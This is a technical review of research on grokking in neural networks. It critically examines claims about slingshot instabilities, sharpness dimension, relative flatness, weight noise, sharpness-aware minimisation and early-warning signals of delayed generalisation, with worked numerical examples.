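Thilak and colleagues suggest that the weights grow until the curvature is too high for stable steps, and that the resulting instability moves them to a different region. They acknowledge that they lack a satisfactory theory. They measure curvature as uᵀHu/‖u‖², where u is the optimiser's update. This value cannot exceed the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and may be far below it, so a peak can mean that the surface has become sharper or that the update has shifted towards a direction that was already sharp.

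Slingshots appeared with Adam, AdamW and the related optimiser RMSProp, but not with plain gradient descent or Adagrad. This fits the rescaling argument, since Adagrad divides by a running total of squared gradients, which never shrinks. Slingshots also appeared in networks made only of linear layers, and when Thilak and colleagues switched off Adam's averaging altogether.

Rounding error may also contribute, since the late loss spikes in *Grokking or Glitching?* disappeared in 64-bit arithmetic. A stability limit would still apply at that precision, so repeating the original slingshot runs in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two causes.

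### Does late generalisation need slingshots?

Thilak and colleagues claim that, without explicit regularisation such as weight decay, grokking happens almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots. On the division task, smaller values of ε produced more slingshots and earlier generalisation. With ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. Every run on a separate set of 18 arithmetic datasets had slingshots and generalised. A transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent and momentum had no slingshots and did not generalise in 1.5 million steps.

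Changing ε is a useful intervention, but it affects more than slingshots. At a logit margin of 15, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ cuts Adam's step from 97 to 3 per cent of its full size. A large ε therefore suppresses almost all late weight movement, including any steady progress towards a generalising solution. The network might have failed to generalise because it had no slingshots or because its weights had nearly stopped moving.

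The experiment with stochastic gradient descent has the same weakness, because its steps shrink with the gradient. A better test would keep Adam's step size during the plateau but prevent the instability, for example by shortening only the steps that exceed the stability limit.

Slingshots are not sufficient for generalisation. Thilak and colleagues found them in networks trained on only 200 images, which they did not expect to generalise, and in some arithmetic runs that never did. When they trained an image transformer on up to 50,000 images, the best test accuracy usually came after slingshots had begun, but for some settings it came before. Notsawo and colleagues, who also tried to forecast generalisation from early oscillations, saw the oscillations continue after their networks had generalised. In a run with many spikes, one is likely to fall near the onset of generalisation even if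 it has no effect.

Direct evidence also shows that slingshots are not always necessary for generalisation. Thilak and colleagues rescaled the last layer's weights and the features entering that layer to a fixed length. With a suitable logit scale, networks trained on division and multiplication generalised without visible instability, and on division generalisation was still late. On subtraction, the same method gave almost perfect test accuracy, although instability appeared very late in training.

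Weight decay also removed the slingshot cycle and led to high test accuracy much sooner. The paper's main text describes this training as stable, but its appendix reports that the loss was still unstable, so the runs with fixed lengths are the clearer counterexample. Both methods control the size of the weights, so neither contradicts the narrower claim about training without regularisation. Thilak and colleagues suggest preventing uncontrolled growth may be the most important factor.

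Other models generalise late without oscillating. The linear regression example with weight decay does so even with infinitely small steps, which cannot overshoot. Tuci and colleagues observed grokking with stochastic gradient descent, and Thilak and colleagues found no slingshots with that optimiser. However, Tuci and colleagues used weight decay and don't report whether the loss spiked.

### From one unstable direction to a dimension

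The way unstable training spreads through weight space may be related to generalisation, even if spikes don't cause it. Tuci and colleagues propose measuring this spread with the sharpness dimension, which depends on the whole Hessian spectrum.

The matrix I − ηH describes how one gradient descent step changes the distance between two nearby weight settings. Its singular values are |1 − ηh| for each Hessian eigenvalue h. The step moves the two settings apart in directions where this value is above 1 and brings them together where it is below 1. Sharpness above 2/η produces expansion, as does any negative eigenvalue. A flat direction has a singular value of exactly 1.

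With a constant learning rate and random batches, the weights may keep moving forever instead of settling at one point. The set where they end up is the attractor. For each k, Tuci and colleagues take the logarithm of the kth-largest singular value, find its highest value anywhere on the attractor, and average this over the randomness of the batches. This gives the numbers λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are expansion rates, not Hessian eigenvalues. If j is the largest number of rates that can be added in order before the total becomes negative, the sharpness dimension is

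D = j + (λ₁ + … + λⱼ) / |λⱼ₊₁|

It is 0 if even the first rate is negative, and equals the number of weights if the total never becomes negative.

Suppose a network has three weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and Hessian eigenvalues of 25, 5 and 1 everywhere on the attractor. The singular values are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.9. In descending order, their logarithms are 0.405, −0.105 and −0.693. The first two add up to 0.300, but all three add up to −0.393, so j = 2 and

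D = 2 + 0.300 / 0.693 = 2.43

A step stretches areas in the first two directions by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 but shrinks three-dimensional volumes to 0.675 of their size. Repeated steps squeeze a cloud of weight settings into a shape with a dimension between two and three. The dimension need not be a whole number because the shape can be a fractal.

If the eigenvalues were 25, 3 and 3 instead, the sharpness would still be 25 and the trace would still be 31, but D would be 2.14. The sharpness dimension therefore contains information that the two usual summaries, sharpness and trace, do not.

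### What the bound assumes

Tuci and colleagues prove that a lower sharpness dimension gives a tighter limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training performance. The theorem covers the worst point on the attractor. The main term of its bound on the loss gap is

2B√(4D ln(1/δ) / n)

where B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples and δ is a small distance in weight space. Other terms depend on δ and on how much information the attractor contains about the training data. Nobody measured this information in the experiments. A second version of the theorem replaces it with an assumption that small changes to the dataset have little effect on the outcome.

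The proof requires a bounded loss that cannot change too quickly as the weights move. Cross-entropy has no upper bound unless something limits the weights or logits. The update rule must also be twice differentiable, which excludes networks with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. No Hessian eigenvalue on the attractor may equal 1/η, because the step would then collapse that direction. The last major assumption is that long-run stretching rates are nearly the same across the attractor.

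Even if all this holds, the bound is probably too loose to be very informative about grokking. Tuci and colleagues trained their modular-addition model on 40 per cent of the 9,409 sums, or about 3,760 examples. With δ = 0.01, the main term is below B only if D is less than about 51. For larger D the bound is uninformative, since the loss gap can never exceed B. The output layer alone has 3,104 weights, and almost every flat direction adds one to the dimension, so D is likely to be far above 51. The evidence for a link with grokking therefore comes from correlations rather than from the size of the bound.

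### The grokking test

For the main test, Tuci and colleagues trained their two-layer network with 32 hidden units on addition modulo 97, using several learning rates, weight decay strengths and random seeds. At each of 100 checkpoints per run, they compared the generalisation gap with the sharpness dimension, the Hessian trace and ordinary sharpness.

The sharpness dimension correlated with the generalisation gap about as well as, or better than, the trace and sharpness. Those two measures were less consistent and did worse in one configuration. The largest expansion rate alone usually did worse than the full dimension, which supports the idea that one extreme direction is not enough to account for the gap.

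In one run of a three-layer network, the sharpness dimension rose while test accuracy was improving slowly, fell steeply when accuracy jumped, and rose again once accuracy had reached 100 per cent. The other measures fell steadily throughout. The steep fall fits a measure of the generalisation gap, but the later rise does not easily fit, because the gap had closed and stayed closed. This network also used ReLU units, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

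Correlations within a single run are weak evidence, because many quantities trend in one direction as training proceeds. Tuci and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation, which checks whether two quantities order pairs of checkpoints the same way. Suppose the gap is constant for 60 checkpoints, then drops to zero for the remaining 40. The number of epochs left to train would have a tie-corrected Kendall correlation of 0.70 with the gap, even though that number contains no information about the network.

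The 100 checkpoints are also not 100 independent tests, because each run has only one transition to generalisation. It would be more informative to check whether the dimension falls earlier in runs that generalise earlier, and whether it stays high in matched runs that never generalise. The second check isn't possible with the main grokking comparison, because all of its runs generalised.

Comparisons between separately trained networks avoid the problem of a shared trend. Tuci and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size. In a network with 12,960 weights, the sharpness dimension correlated with the gap more strongly than the other measures did. In one with 278,800 weights, its correlation was again the strongest over all combinations, but the measures performed similarly when only the learning rate or only the batch size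 varied. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the learning rate, which appears in its formula. The dimension also had a fairly consistent positive correlation with the gap in a language model with 124 million weights. When that model was trained with AdamW, ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps.

### A theory of the end point and a different optimiser

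The theory would be hard to apply to a plateau even with better correlations, because it concerns the attractor, where training ends up after an unlimited number of steps, and the plateau comes before that. The sharpness dimension also cannot change during a run. It is a single number for a given dataset and optimiser, because its definition takes the highest values over the whole attractor and averages over the random batches. The curve in the experiments is a local estimate from the Hessian at each checkpoint, and the theorem doesn't relate that estimate to the gap at the same checkpoint.

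The estimate also leaves out momentum and weight decay, which the two-layer grokking runs used. Its matrix, I − ηH, describes plain gradient descent. With momentum, the next step depends on past gradients as well as the current weights, so a matrix for the weights alone is incomplete.

Weight decay shrinks distances in a flat direction only slightly, but the effect adds up over thousands of flat directions. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.001, each step multiplies these distances by 0.9999. About 4,050 such directions would cancel the expansion in one direction that stretches by a factor of 1.5. If the calculation ignores weight decay, no number of flat directions can cancel that expansion, so they all count towards the dimension.

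The analysis would need an even larger change to cover Adam, because Adam's steps depend on the rescaled Hessian and on running averages that change during training. Tuci and colleagues leave adaptive optimisers for future work, although most of the best-known grokking experiments, including those with slingshots, use Adam or AdamW.

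## Does the network become flatter when it generalises, and does that matter?

The oldest evidence linking flatness to grokking is in an appendix to the first paper on the subject. Power and colleagues trained networks to compose permutations of five objects. The networks started from different random weights and trained for the same number of steps, by which time about half had reached high test accuracy. For each network they computed Keskar's sharpness measure, the largest relative rise in loss within a small box around the weights. Sharper networks were less accurate on unseen examples, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.795 (p < 0.000014).

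The appendix mentions only "multiple networks", but a sample of 20 would give exactly this coefficient and, with a one-sided test, this p-value. The correlation is strong, but it may only reflect a difference between networks that generalised and networks that did not. Suppose there were ten of each, and every network that generalised was flatter than every network that did not. The coefficient would then average −0.75 even if sharpness had no relation to accuracy within either group.

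Power and colleagues called the investigation preliminary and took the result to suggest that grokking may happen only after the weights reach a flatter region. But they measured each network only once, after training, so they could not establish whether it flattened before it generalised. A network that generalised early also had more time to flatten afterwards.

### A measure that ignores some rescalings

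To study the order of events, Han and colleagues followed networks through training. They did not use ordinary sharpness, because rescaling the weights can change it without changing the network's output. They used relative flatness, which one of them, Henning Petzka, had introduced with others in 2021. For one layer, it is

κ = Σₛ,ₛ′ (wₛ · wₛ′) Tr(Hₛ,ₛ′)

where wₛ is row s of the layer's weight matrix, Hₛ,ₛ′ is the block of second derivatives for rows s and s′, and Tr is the trace. Despite the name, a high value means a sharp solution.

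Scaling the curvature by the size of the weights cancels the effect of certain rescalings. In the product model, the curvature for the weight b is a², so multiplying by b² gives a relative flatness of a²b². This equals 1 everywhere on the valley floor, including at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), where ordinary sharpness is 2 and 100.01 respectively.

For the last layer of a classifier trained with cross-entropy, Han and colleagues use a formula that is cheaper to compute. At a minimum it is an upper bound on κ. For each example it is

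‖W‖² (1 − ‖p‖²) ‖φ‖²

where W holds the last layer's weights, p the predicted probabilities and φ the features entering the layer. The middle factor measures uncertainty. It is 0 when the network is certain and 1 − 1/C when it gives all C answers the same probability.

This formula's value can change a great deal while the network's answers stay the same. Harwani objects that it depends on confidence, so doubling W can lower it sharply. Adding the same vector to every row of W can make ‖W‖² and the bound arbitrarily large, even though it shifts all the logits for an example equally and so leaves the probabilities and the exact κ unchanged.

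### When does relative flatness fall?

Han and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the modular arithmetic data for a million steps, with the same learning rate and weight decay as in the addition run. They averaged the curves over three random seeds. Relative flatness stayed high through the plateau and fell sharply at about the time test accuracy began to rise.

They also tracked neural collapse, in which the features of examples with the same answer gather around a common mean. Their measure of it adds up, over all pairs of classes,

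(V₁ + V₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

where V₁ and V₂ are the spreads of the two classes and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. Low values mean tight, well-separated clusters. This measure had already started to fall on the plateau, so clustering alone did not coincide with generalisation as closely as flatness did.

The timing is consistent with flatness causing generalisation, but it fits other explanations equally well. Learning the general rule could flatten the surface, or shrinking weights could cause both the flattening and the generalisation. Plotting the weight norm, the uncertainty and the feature norm separately would show which factor of the formula drives the fall. If the three runs generalise at different steps, averaging them can also hide a short lag between the two curves, because both averages start to change with the earliest run and finish with the latest.

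In their March 2026 preprint *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, Acharya and Dhakal argue that the generalising solution is sharper than the memorising one. They used AdamW to train a network with two hidden layers on modular addition. For addition modulo 41, they report a sharpness 721 times the initial stability limit, which depends on Adam's constant ε. In their account, the network cannot settle at the sharp solution until the running average of squared gradients grows and raises this limit.

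A sharpness of 721 times the limit is only about 0.14, because the limit is 0.0002 with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ and their learning rate of 0.0001. The result need not contradict Han and colleagues, whose measure, relative flatness, weights curvature by the size of the weights. If the weights shrink enough, that measure can fall while ordinary sharpness rises.

### What happens when training rewards sharpness?

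Timing alone could not settle the matter, as Han and colleagues recognised, so they changed the training loss to

L = cross-entropy − λκ

where λ sets the strength of the extra term. Minimising this loss rewards the network for a high κ, which pushes it towards sharp solutions. They trained image classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They also fine-tuned two small language models, TinyBERT and DistilGPT2, on SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades.

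All of these networks still reached nearly 100 per cent training accuracy, but they did worse on unseen examples. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was about 60 per cent, compared with about 78 per cent in normal training. On ImageNet-100 it was about 38 per cent instead of 43.

When Han and colleagues removed the reward at epoch 200 on CIFAR-10 and epoch 150 on ImageNet-100, accuracy rose to about the normal level. The relative flatness measure fell from 2,209.94 to 1.91 on CIFAR-10 and from 22,212.75 to 313.22 on ImageNet-100. The language models recovered in the same way. Han and colleagues call this strong evidence that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, although elsewhere in the paper they write "potentially necessary".

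The size of these values reveals what the reward did to the networks. To keep training stable, Han and colleagues scaled the features to length 1 and capped the norm of W. Their formula therefore cannot exceed the squared cap multiplied by 1 − 1/C. The reward pushed the networks close to that ceiling in every task:

| Task | Cap on ‖W‖ | Highest possible value | Measured value | Accuracy with reward (%) | Normal accuracy (%) |
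|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 2,250 | 2,210 | 60 | 78 |
| ImageNet-100 | 150 | 22,275 | 22,213 | 38 | 43 |
| SST-5, TinyBERT | 30 | 720 | Above 700 | 38 | 44 |
| SST-5, DistilGPT2 | 30 | 720 | Above 600 | 37 | 45 |

A value that high is possible only if the network's predictions are extremely uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the average uncertainty must have been at least 0.884, where 0.9 means equal probabilities for all ten classes. If the wrong classes have equal probabilities, the right class gets only about 22 per cent. Han and colleagues softened the probabilities when they computed the reward. If the measured value includes this softening, the network's actual probability for the right class would be about 42 per cent, still very low for an example it has learned.

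The paper acknowledges that the two objectives conflict, because cross-entropy reduces uncertainty while the reward works only when uncertainty is high. The experiment therefore changes confidence as well as sharpness, and either could have caused the lower accuracy. Rewarding uncertainty directly, without also rewarding large weights, would help separate their effects.

The recovery also has more than one possible cause. On CIFAR-10, after removing the reward, Han and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, let it decline on a fixed schedule, added weight decay and stopped scaling the features. They made these changes to help the network leave the sharp region, so the experiment does not show how much of the recovery came from removing the reward. The delay differs from ordinary grokking, where nobody changes the loss just before accuracy rises, and Han and colleagues leave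 open how far the two share a mechanism.

### Is flatness necessary?

Even in the most extreme version of the experiment, the sharp CIFAR-10 network was right six times as often as random guessing. Milder versions reduced accuracy much less. When the cap on ‖W‖ was lowered to 20, accuracy was about 75 per cent. The highest possible relative flatness was then 360, and Han and colleagues describe the measured value as still high. With the original cap but a tenth of the reward, accuracy was only slightly below normal and relative flatness stayed high. They concluded that moderate settings can drive a network to sharp minima without much loss of accuracy.

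A cap of 100 had the opposite effect. Relative flatness rose to nearly four times its value in the main experiment and accuracy settled near 50 per cent, although the network had not finished fitting its training data. This increase in sharpness therefore accompanied worse generalisation, at least when confidence was very low. The result supports the claim that extreme sharpness of this kind is harmful, which is weaker than the claim that generalisation requires flatness.

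Han and colleagues contrast these results with an experiment on neural collapse, in which they trained a CIFAR-10 network with a reward for spreading out its clusters. At a reward strength of 0.001, the clusters loosened but accuracy and relative flatness stayed about the same, so they concluded that collapse is unnecessary for generalisation. At 0.01, however, training became unstable, and accuracy on unseen images stayed below 60 per cent before falling to chance. The sharpness reward also did serious damage at 0.01 and little at 0.001. The same strength may not affect training equally in the two experiments, but the contrast between flatness and collapse depends partly on which strength is compared.

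They also prove that neural collapse leads to flatness, and the proof again works through confidence. Under perfect collapse, the last layer's weights are a constant c times the class means, measured from their common centre. For k classes at a distance M from the centre, relative flatness is at most about

c² k³ M⁴ e^(−cM²k/(k − 1))

when c is large. With ten classes and M = 1, doubling c from 10 to 20 lowers this bound about 17,000-fold. The features do not move and no answer changes. A network can therefore become almost perfectly flat by this measure without any improvement in its test accuracy.

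Han and colleagues argue that most general criticism of flatness targets measures that change under harmless rescaling, whereas relative flatness cancels many of these changes. They consider it an open question whether the criticism also applies to relative flatness. They add that the theory holds only if small changes in the features do not change the correct label and the features of the training examples represent the wider data. A flat network whose features are unrepresentative can still generalise badly.

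Because of the second condition, a flat memorising network does not refute their claim. They estimated how well the features represented the data during the grokking runs and found that this improved when test accuracy first rose. The result is consistent with the theory but makes it harder to test, since flatness and representative features appear together. Someone who finds a flat network that fails to generalise can always attribute the failure to its features. A sharp network that generalises well would be a more direct counterexample.

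Trying to make networks flatter has had less effect than making them sharper. Han and colleagues report that encouraging flat minima does not substantially improve generalisation, and suggest that relative flatness may be more useful for diagnosis than as a training target. One explanation they offer is that ordinary training already favours flat solutions. Grokking is a good test of this explanation because an ordinary run spends thousands of steps at a solution that generalises badly.

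### Why noise in the weights penalises curvature

Adding random noise to the weights is a simple way to encourage flatness. Let ε be a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let σ be the strength of the noise. To second order,

L(w + σε) ≈ L(w) + σ g·ε + ½σ² εᵀHε

The middle term averages to zero. In the last term, as in Hutchinson's estimator, only the diagonal of the Hessian survives the averaging:

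E[L(w + σε)] ≈ L(w) + ½σ² trace(H)

Training on noisy weights therefore minimises, on average, the loss plus a penalty on the Hessian trace.

On the valley floor of the product model, the exact average of the noisy loss is ½σ²(a² + b²) + ½σ⁴. With σ = 0.1, this is about 0.50 at (10, 0.1) and 0.01 at (1, 1), so the noise pushes the weights towards (1, 1). Weight decay of strength σ² would push them along the floor in the same way, because the Hessian's trace there equals the squared weight norm. If noise speeds up generalisation in a larger network, it may do so by shrinking the weights.

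The middle term vanishes only on average, and in a single draw it can be much larger than the curvature term. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, cancel it by drawing a perturbation u and averaging the gradients at w + u and w − u. When they fine-tuned an image network on three datasets, ordinary Gaussian noise raised test accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. The two-sided version raised it by 1.4 to 4.9 points but needed twice as many gradient computations as standard training. In separate measurements, the trace formula predicted the rise in loss with an error below 3 per cent.

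### Does noise bring generalisation forward?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested weight noise on grokking in *A Hessian View of Grokking in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on arithmetic and found that grokking required strong weight decay on several tasks, but that this decay also made the training loss oscillate strongly. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights smoothed the loss and accelerated grokking by at least 50 per cent on seven tasks, compared with existing methods.

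The results are encouragingly consistent across tasks, and the method follows directly from the trace argument. But the gain comes from combining noise with strong weight decay, so this does not establish that flatness alone causes generalisation. Noise also made training steadier. Without loss spikes undoing its progress, a network might generalise sooner even if its final curvature were the same.

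Noise without weight decay has had mixed results. On the permutation task, Power and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to the weights, or to Adam's updates, helped networks generalise within 100,000 steps, but weight decay helped much more.

Acharya and Dhakal trained networks on addition modulo 23 and 67 and found that adding noise to the updates of plain stochastic gradient descent did not produce grokking. They conclude that generalisation requires an optimiser that redirects noise as adaptive optimisers do. But plain stochastic gradient descent may have failed because its steps shrink with the gradient and so move the weights too little. The noise also stayed in the weights and accumulated from step to step, whereas the trace argument assumes noise that is removed after each gradient computation.

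Similar gains are possible without perturbing the weights. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) uses a regulariser that encourages similar outputs on an input and a randomly altered copy. On modular addition, the regulariser cut the time to generalise from about 4,500 to 3,300 iterations. Sensitivity to input changes is a property of the function the network computes, and it may matter more directly for test accuracy than sensitivity to weight changes.

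### Sharpness-aware training on grokking tasks

Harwani ran the most direct test of whether seeking flat regions is enough. His October 2026 preprint uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes two gradients at each step. It first moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖, and computes the gradient there. It then returns to w and applies that second gradient. The loss at the uphill point is approximately

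L(w) + ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ² (gᵀHg / ‖g‖²)

so SAM penalises both the length of the gradient and the curvature along it. Weight noise penalises average curvature over all directions, whereas SAM concentrates on a direction in which the loss rises steeply.

Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers to add modulo 97 or 113, using 30 per cent of the sums as training data. Values of ρ ranged from 0.01 to 1.25, and each setting had five random seeds. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, while 99 per cent of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, did. The table gives averages for the one-layer network on addition modulo 97, with curvature measured at the end of training.

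| Training | Runs that generalised | Test accuracy (%) | Sharpness | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | 26 | 0.0017 | 27 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 99.9 | 0.16 | 15 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 36 | 0.000036 | 0.26 |
| SAM and weight decay, ρ = 0.75 | 5 of 5 | 99.8 | 0.92 | 784 |

The flattest networks failed to generalise, which is good evidence that flatness is not sufficient. The sharpest networks did generalise, which also challenges the claim that flatness is necessary. On Han and colleagues' measure, relative flatness, a higher value means a sharper surface. Networks trained with SAM and weight decay had about 3,000 times the value of those trained with SAM alone, yet answered almost every unseen example correctly.

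These numbers call for caution for three reasons. Networks without weight decay can grow very confident, which flattens the surface even without SAM, and the unregularised networks in the table were already about 90 times flatter than those with weight decay. The measurements also come from the end of training, so a network could have been flat when it generalised and become sharper later. Finally, the supposedly memorising networks answered 26 to 36 per cent of unseen sums correctly, far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing, so they had done more than memorise.

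Harwani also reports sharpness divided by the squared weight norm to correct for scale. To measure sensitivity to a fixed percentage change in the weights, one would multiply by the squared norm instead. The networks trained with SAM alone would then still be several thousand times flatter than those trained with SAM and weight decay, so the flatness hypothesis still fails here.

### SAM speeds up generalisation, but perhaps not by flattening

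Adding SAM to weight decay usually made networks generalise sooner. Measured in epochs, the best median speed-ups were 4.0 and 3.4 times for the one-layer networks and 2.0 and 1.6 times for the two-layer ones. Each SAM step needs two gradient computations, so measured in gradient computations the speed-ups halve to 2.0, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.8, and SAM reduced computation only for the one-layer networks. Harwani found similar gains in epochs on image and text tasks, but did not try to isolate what causes generalisation in those tasks.

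He attributes the speed-up to flatness because the speed-up generally increased with ρ until ρ became too large for SAM's approximation. But in 17 of the 18 combinations of task and ρ, the one-layer networks trained with SAM and weight decay ended up sharper on average than those trained with weight decay alone. The two-layer networks trained with SAM ended up flatter than the comparison networks, but the comparison networks had become unstable and averaged only 82 to 88 per cent test accuracy at the end. SAM could be helping by changing the direction of the gradient, regardless of its effect on curvature.

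Harwani constructs by hand a memorising network and a generalising network for a simple task, to explain how SAM could speed up generalisation without causing it. The inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. The memorising network has one hidden unit for each training example, which responds only to that example. The smallest version of the generalising network has four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two numbers.

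With d = 10, 100 training examples and Harwani's scale parameter set to 1, the memorising and generalising solutions both have a Hessian trace of 12, but their squared weight norms are 9,200 and 16 respectively. Weight decay would therefore favour the generalising solution, while a penalty on the trace would be the same for both.

The construction supports the claim about weight norm better than it supports the explanation of SAM's speed-up. Harwani shows that SAM has a lower stability limit than gradient descent, so it can push the weights away from a memorising solution where gradient descent would settle. But in this construction the memorising solution has a sharpness of 0.12, while the generalising one has a sharpness of at least 1, because many examples share each of its hidden units and their curvature adds up. Any SAM setting that makes the memorising solution unstable would therefore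 make the generalising one unstable too.

Weight norm is not a universal criterion either. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang et al. (2025) built an optimiser that removes the delay and finds generalising solutions with high weight norms. Harwani therefore limits his causal claim to full-batch training with AdamW and SAM.

### Correlation, timing and intervention

The correlation between sharpness and accuracy changes sign between experiments. Among the networks that Power and colleagues tested, flatter ones generalised better. Among the one-layer networks that Harwani trained with different methods, those that generalised ended up much sharper than those that did not. Harwani's comparison mixes runs with and without weight decay, and weight decay changes confidence, so neither result shows how sharpness relates to accuracy among networks with equal confidence and weight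 norm.

The best evidence on timing is that relative flatness, a measure on which lower values mean flatter, falls as test accuracy rises. Not every curvature measure follows this pattern. Acharya and Dhakal describe the generalising solution as sharper. In one run, the sharpness dimension rose again after test accuracy had reached 100 per cent.

The interventions suggest that flatness plays a more limited role than the title of Han and colleagues' paper implies. Flatness alone did not make networks generalise, and networks forced into sharp regions still partly generalised. Noise and SAM can shorten the delay when weight decay is already in use, but they also change the stability of training and the direction of the updates. A stricter test would hold weight norm and confidence fixed during the plateau, vary only the curvature, and record when each network generalised.

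## Can early measurements predict late generalisation?

Curvature could help to forecast late generalisation even if it does not cause it. A forecast can mean three things, and each needs different evidence. Predictions of whether a run will generalise must be tested on some runs that never do, because a method that always predicts generalisation is right about all the others. Predictions of when a run will generalise must give a number of steps to compare with the actual number. Detecting that the change has begun requires a signal that appears before test accuracy rises and does not appear in runs that only memorise.

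### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

Notsawo and colleagues tried to predict early whether a network would generalise, so that researchers could stop runs that wouldn't. They had noticed that the learning curves of networks that generalise tend to oscillate. They trained transformers on half of the data for 10,000 steps, using a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths. For each run, they measured the spectral energy of the training loss over the first 400 steps. To calculate this, they split the loss curve into waves of different frequencies and added up the squared amplitudes. If the curve averages zero, the result is proportional to its variance.

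They connect these oscillations to the loss surface by treating training as gradient flow, in which the weights follow dw/dt = −g continuously. The chain rule then gives

dL/dt = g·(dw/dt) = −‖g‖²

Differentiating again, and using the fact that the gradient changes at the rate H(dw/dt) = −Hg, gives

d²L/dt² = −2g·(dg/dt) = 2gᵀHg

Curvature along the gradient therefore affects how quickly the loss's rate of fall changes.

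However, these equations cannot describe an oscillating loss, because under gradient flow dL/dt = −‖g‖², which is never positive. The experiments used AdamW, whose finite steps can overshoot. Even with infinitely small steps, weight decay of strength λ adds −λg·w to dL/dt, a term that is positive whenever shrinking the weights would raise the loss. The early oscillations may well depend on curvature, but the two formulas do not show how.

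The evidence for the forecast is that a map of early spectral energy across the grid looks similar to a map of final test accuracy. Generalisation was most common with small learning rates and weak decay. Large learning rates increased the oscillations without leading to generalisation, although this was often visible only later in training. Strong oscillation is therefore not a reliable sign of generalisation. Notsawo and colleagues add that either a positive or a negative correlation could be informative, but a forecast must specify the direction of the correlation in advance.

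The early energy may also reflect the overall fall in training loss rather than oscillation. The addition network fitted its training data in under 300 steps, so the 400-step window can contain the whole fall from about 4.57 to nearly zero. An abrupt fall halfway through the window would give the curve a variance of 5.2, whereas a steady oscillation with an amplitude of 0.1 has a variance of only 0.005. A low-pass filter keeps such slow changes, although the paper says it removes them. The energy map might therefore mainly separate networks that learned something in 400 steps from networks that learned nothing.

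The predicted outcome is also broader than grokking, because Notsawo and colleagues count every run that generalises as grokking, however short the delay. They label a run as a failure if it has not generalised by 1,000 steps after the time expected for its share of training data. That expected time follows a power law in the training share alone, but the actual time also depends on the learning rate and weight decay, so some runs labelled as failures could have generalised with more training.

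### Does the order of two gradient steps give a warning?

In his single-task arithmetic experiments, Xu looked for a sign that the change had begun. His measure, the commutator defect, compares two gradient steps taken in opposite orders. Take two random batches of training examples, A and B. A step on A followed by a step on B leads from w to

w − ηg_A(w) − ηg_B(w − ηg_A) ≈ w − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

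because moving by −ηg_A changes B's gradient by about −ηH_B g_A. In the opposite order, the last term is η²H_A g_B. To leading order, the two end points therefore differ by

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The defect is the length of this difference divided by the product of the two step lengths, ‖ηg_A‖‖ηg_B‖. Measuring it takes four gradient computations per pair of batches and no explicit Hessian. Xu used a fixed η of 0.001 and took the median over nine pairs.

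Xu treats the defect as a measure of curvature, but it also depends on the size of the gradients. Halving both gradients halves the numerator and quarters the denominator, so the defect doubles even if the Hessians stay the same. Suppose a model has one weight and its two batches have losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)², so the curvature is 1 everywhere. At w = 10 the gradients are 9 and 11 and the defect is 2/99, or about 0.02. At w = 0 the gradients are −1 and 1 and the defect is 2, which is 99 times larger. In a classifier, curvature shrinks along with the gradients as the network becomes confident, which offsets some of this effect. A rising defect can still come from sharper curvature, smaller gradients or both.

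Xu trained two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97, with three random seeds each. The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times the median of its first three readings. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the networks generalised on four of the operations, typically after 1,900 to 3,400 steps. In all 12 of these runs, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps (mean 1,117) before test accuracy reached 90 per cent. In one addition run it came at step 2,000, long after the network had fitted its training data, so it was not just marking the end of fitting.

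Xu reports a sign test with p = 2⁻¹², the chance of 12 heads in 12 coin tosses. This test assumes that without a real link the alarm would be as likely to come after generalisation as before it. But many events, including perfect training accuracy, always come before late generalisation, so they would pass the same test. Xu also measures the alarm's lead up to the point where accuracy on unseen data reaches 90 per cent, so the lead includes part of the rise the alarm is supposed to precede.

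### False alarms and missed runs

The defect is a poor predictor of whether a run will generalise. Runs on the other two operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never generalised, but their defects still grew to 30 to 50 times their early values, well past the tenfold criterion. If all 18 runs with weight decay met that criterion, its prediction was correct in 12 of them, no better than always predicting generalisation.

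By the end of training, the defect had grown at least 513-fold in the successful runs and at most 47-fold in the failures. But Xu acknowledges that the two groups' early curves overlap, so this gap is clear only in hindsight. Without weight decay, the operations that normally generalise usually failed to do so, even though the defect grew by a comparable amount. He concludes that the defect can show that the loss surface is changing, but not whether the change will lead to generalisation.

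Some runs also generalised without a detectable alarm. In a sweep of six learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01, the same four operations generalised at every rate. If every seed succeeded, 72 runs generalised, but only 43 had a detectable alarm. At the two highest rates, networks generalised within about 1,000 steps, so an alarm would have been of little use. The alarm's lead over generalisation was 95 per cent of the time to generalisation at the lowest rate and 24 per cent at 0.003.

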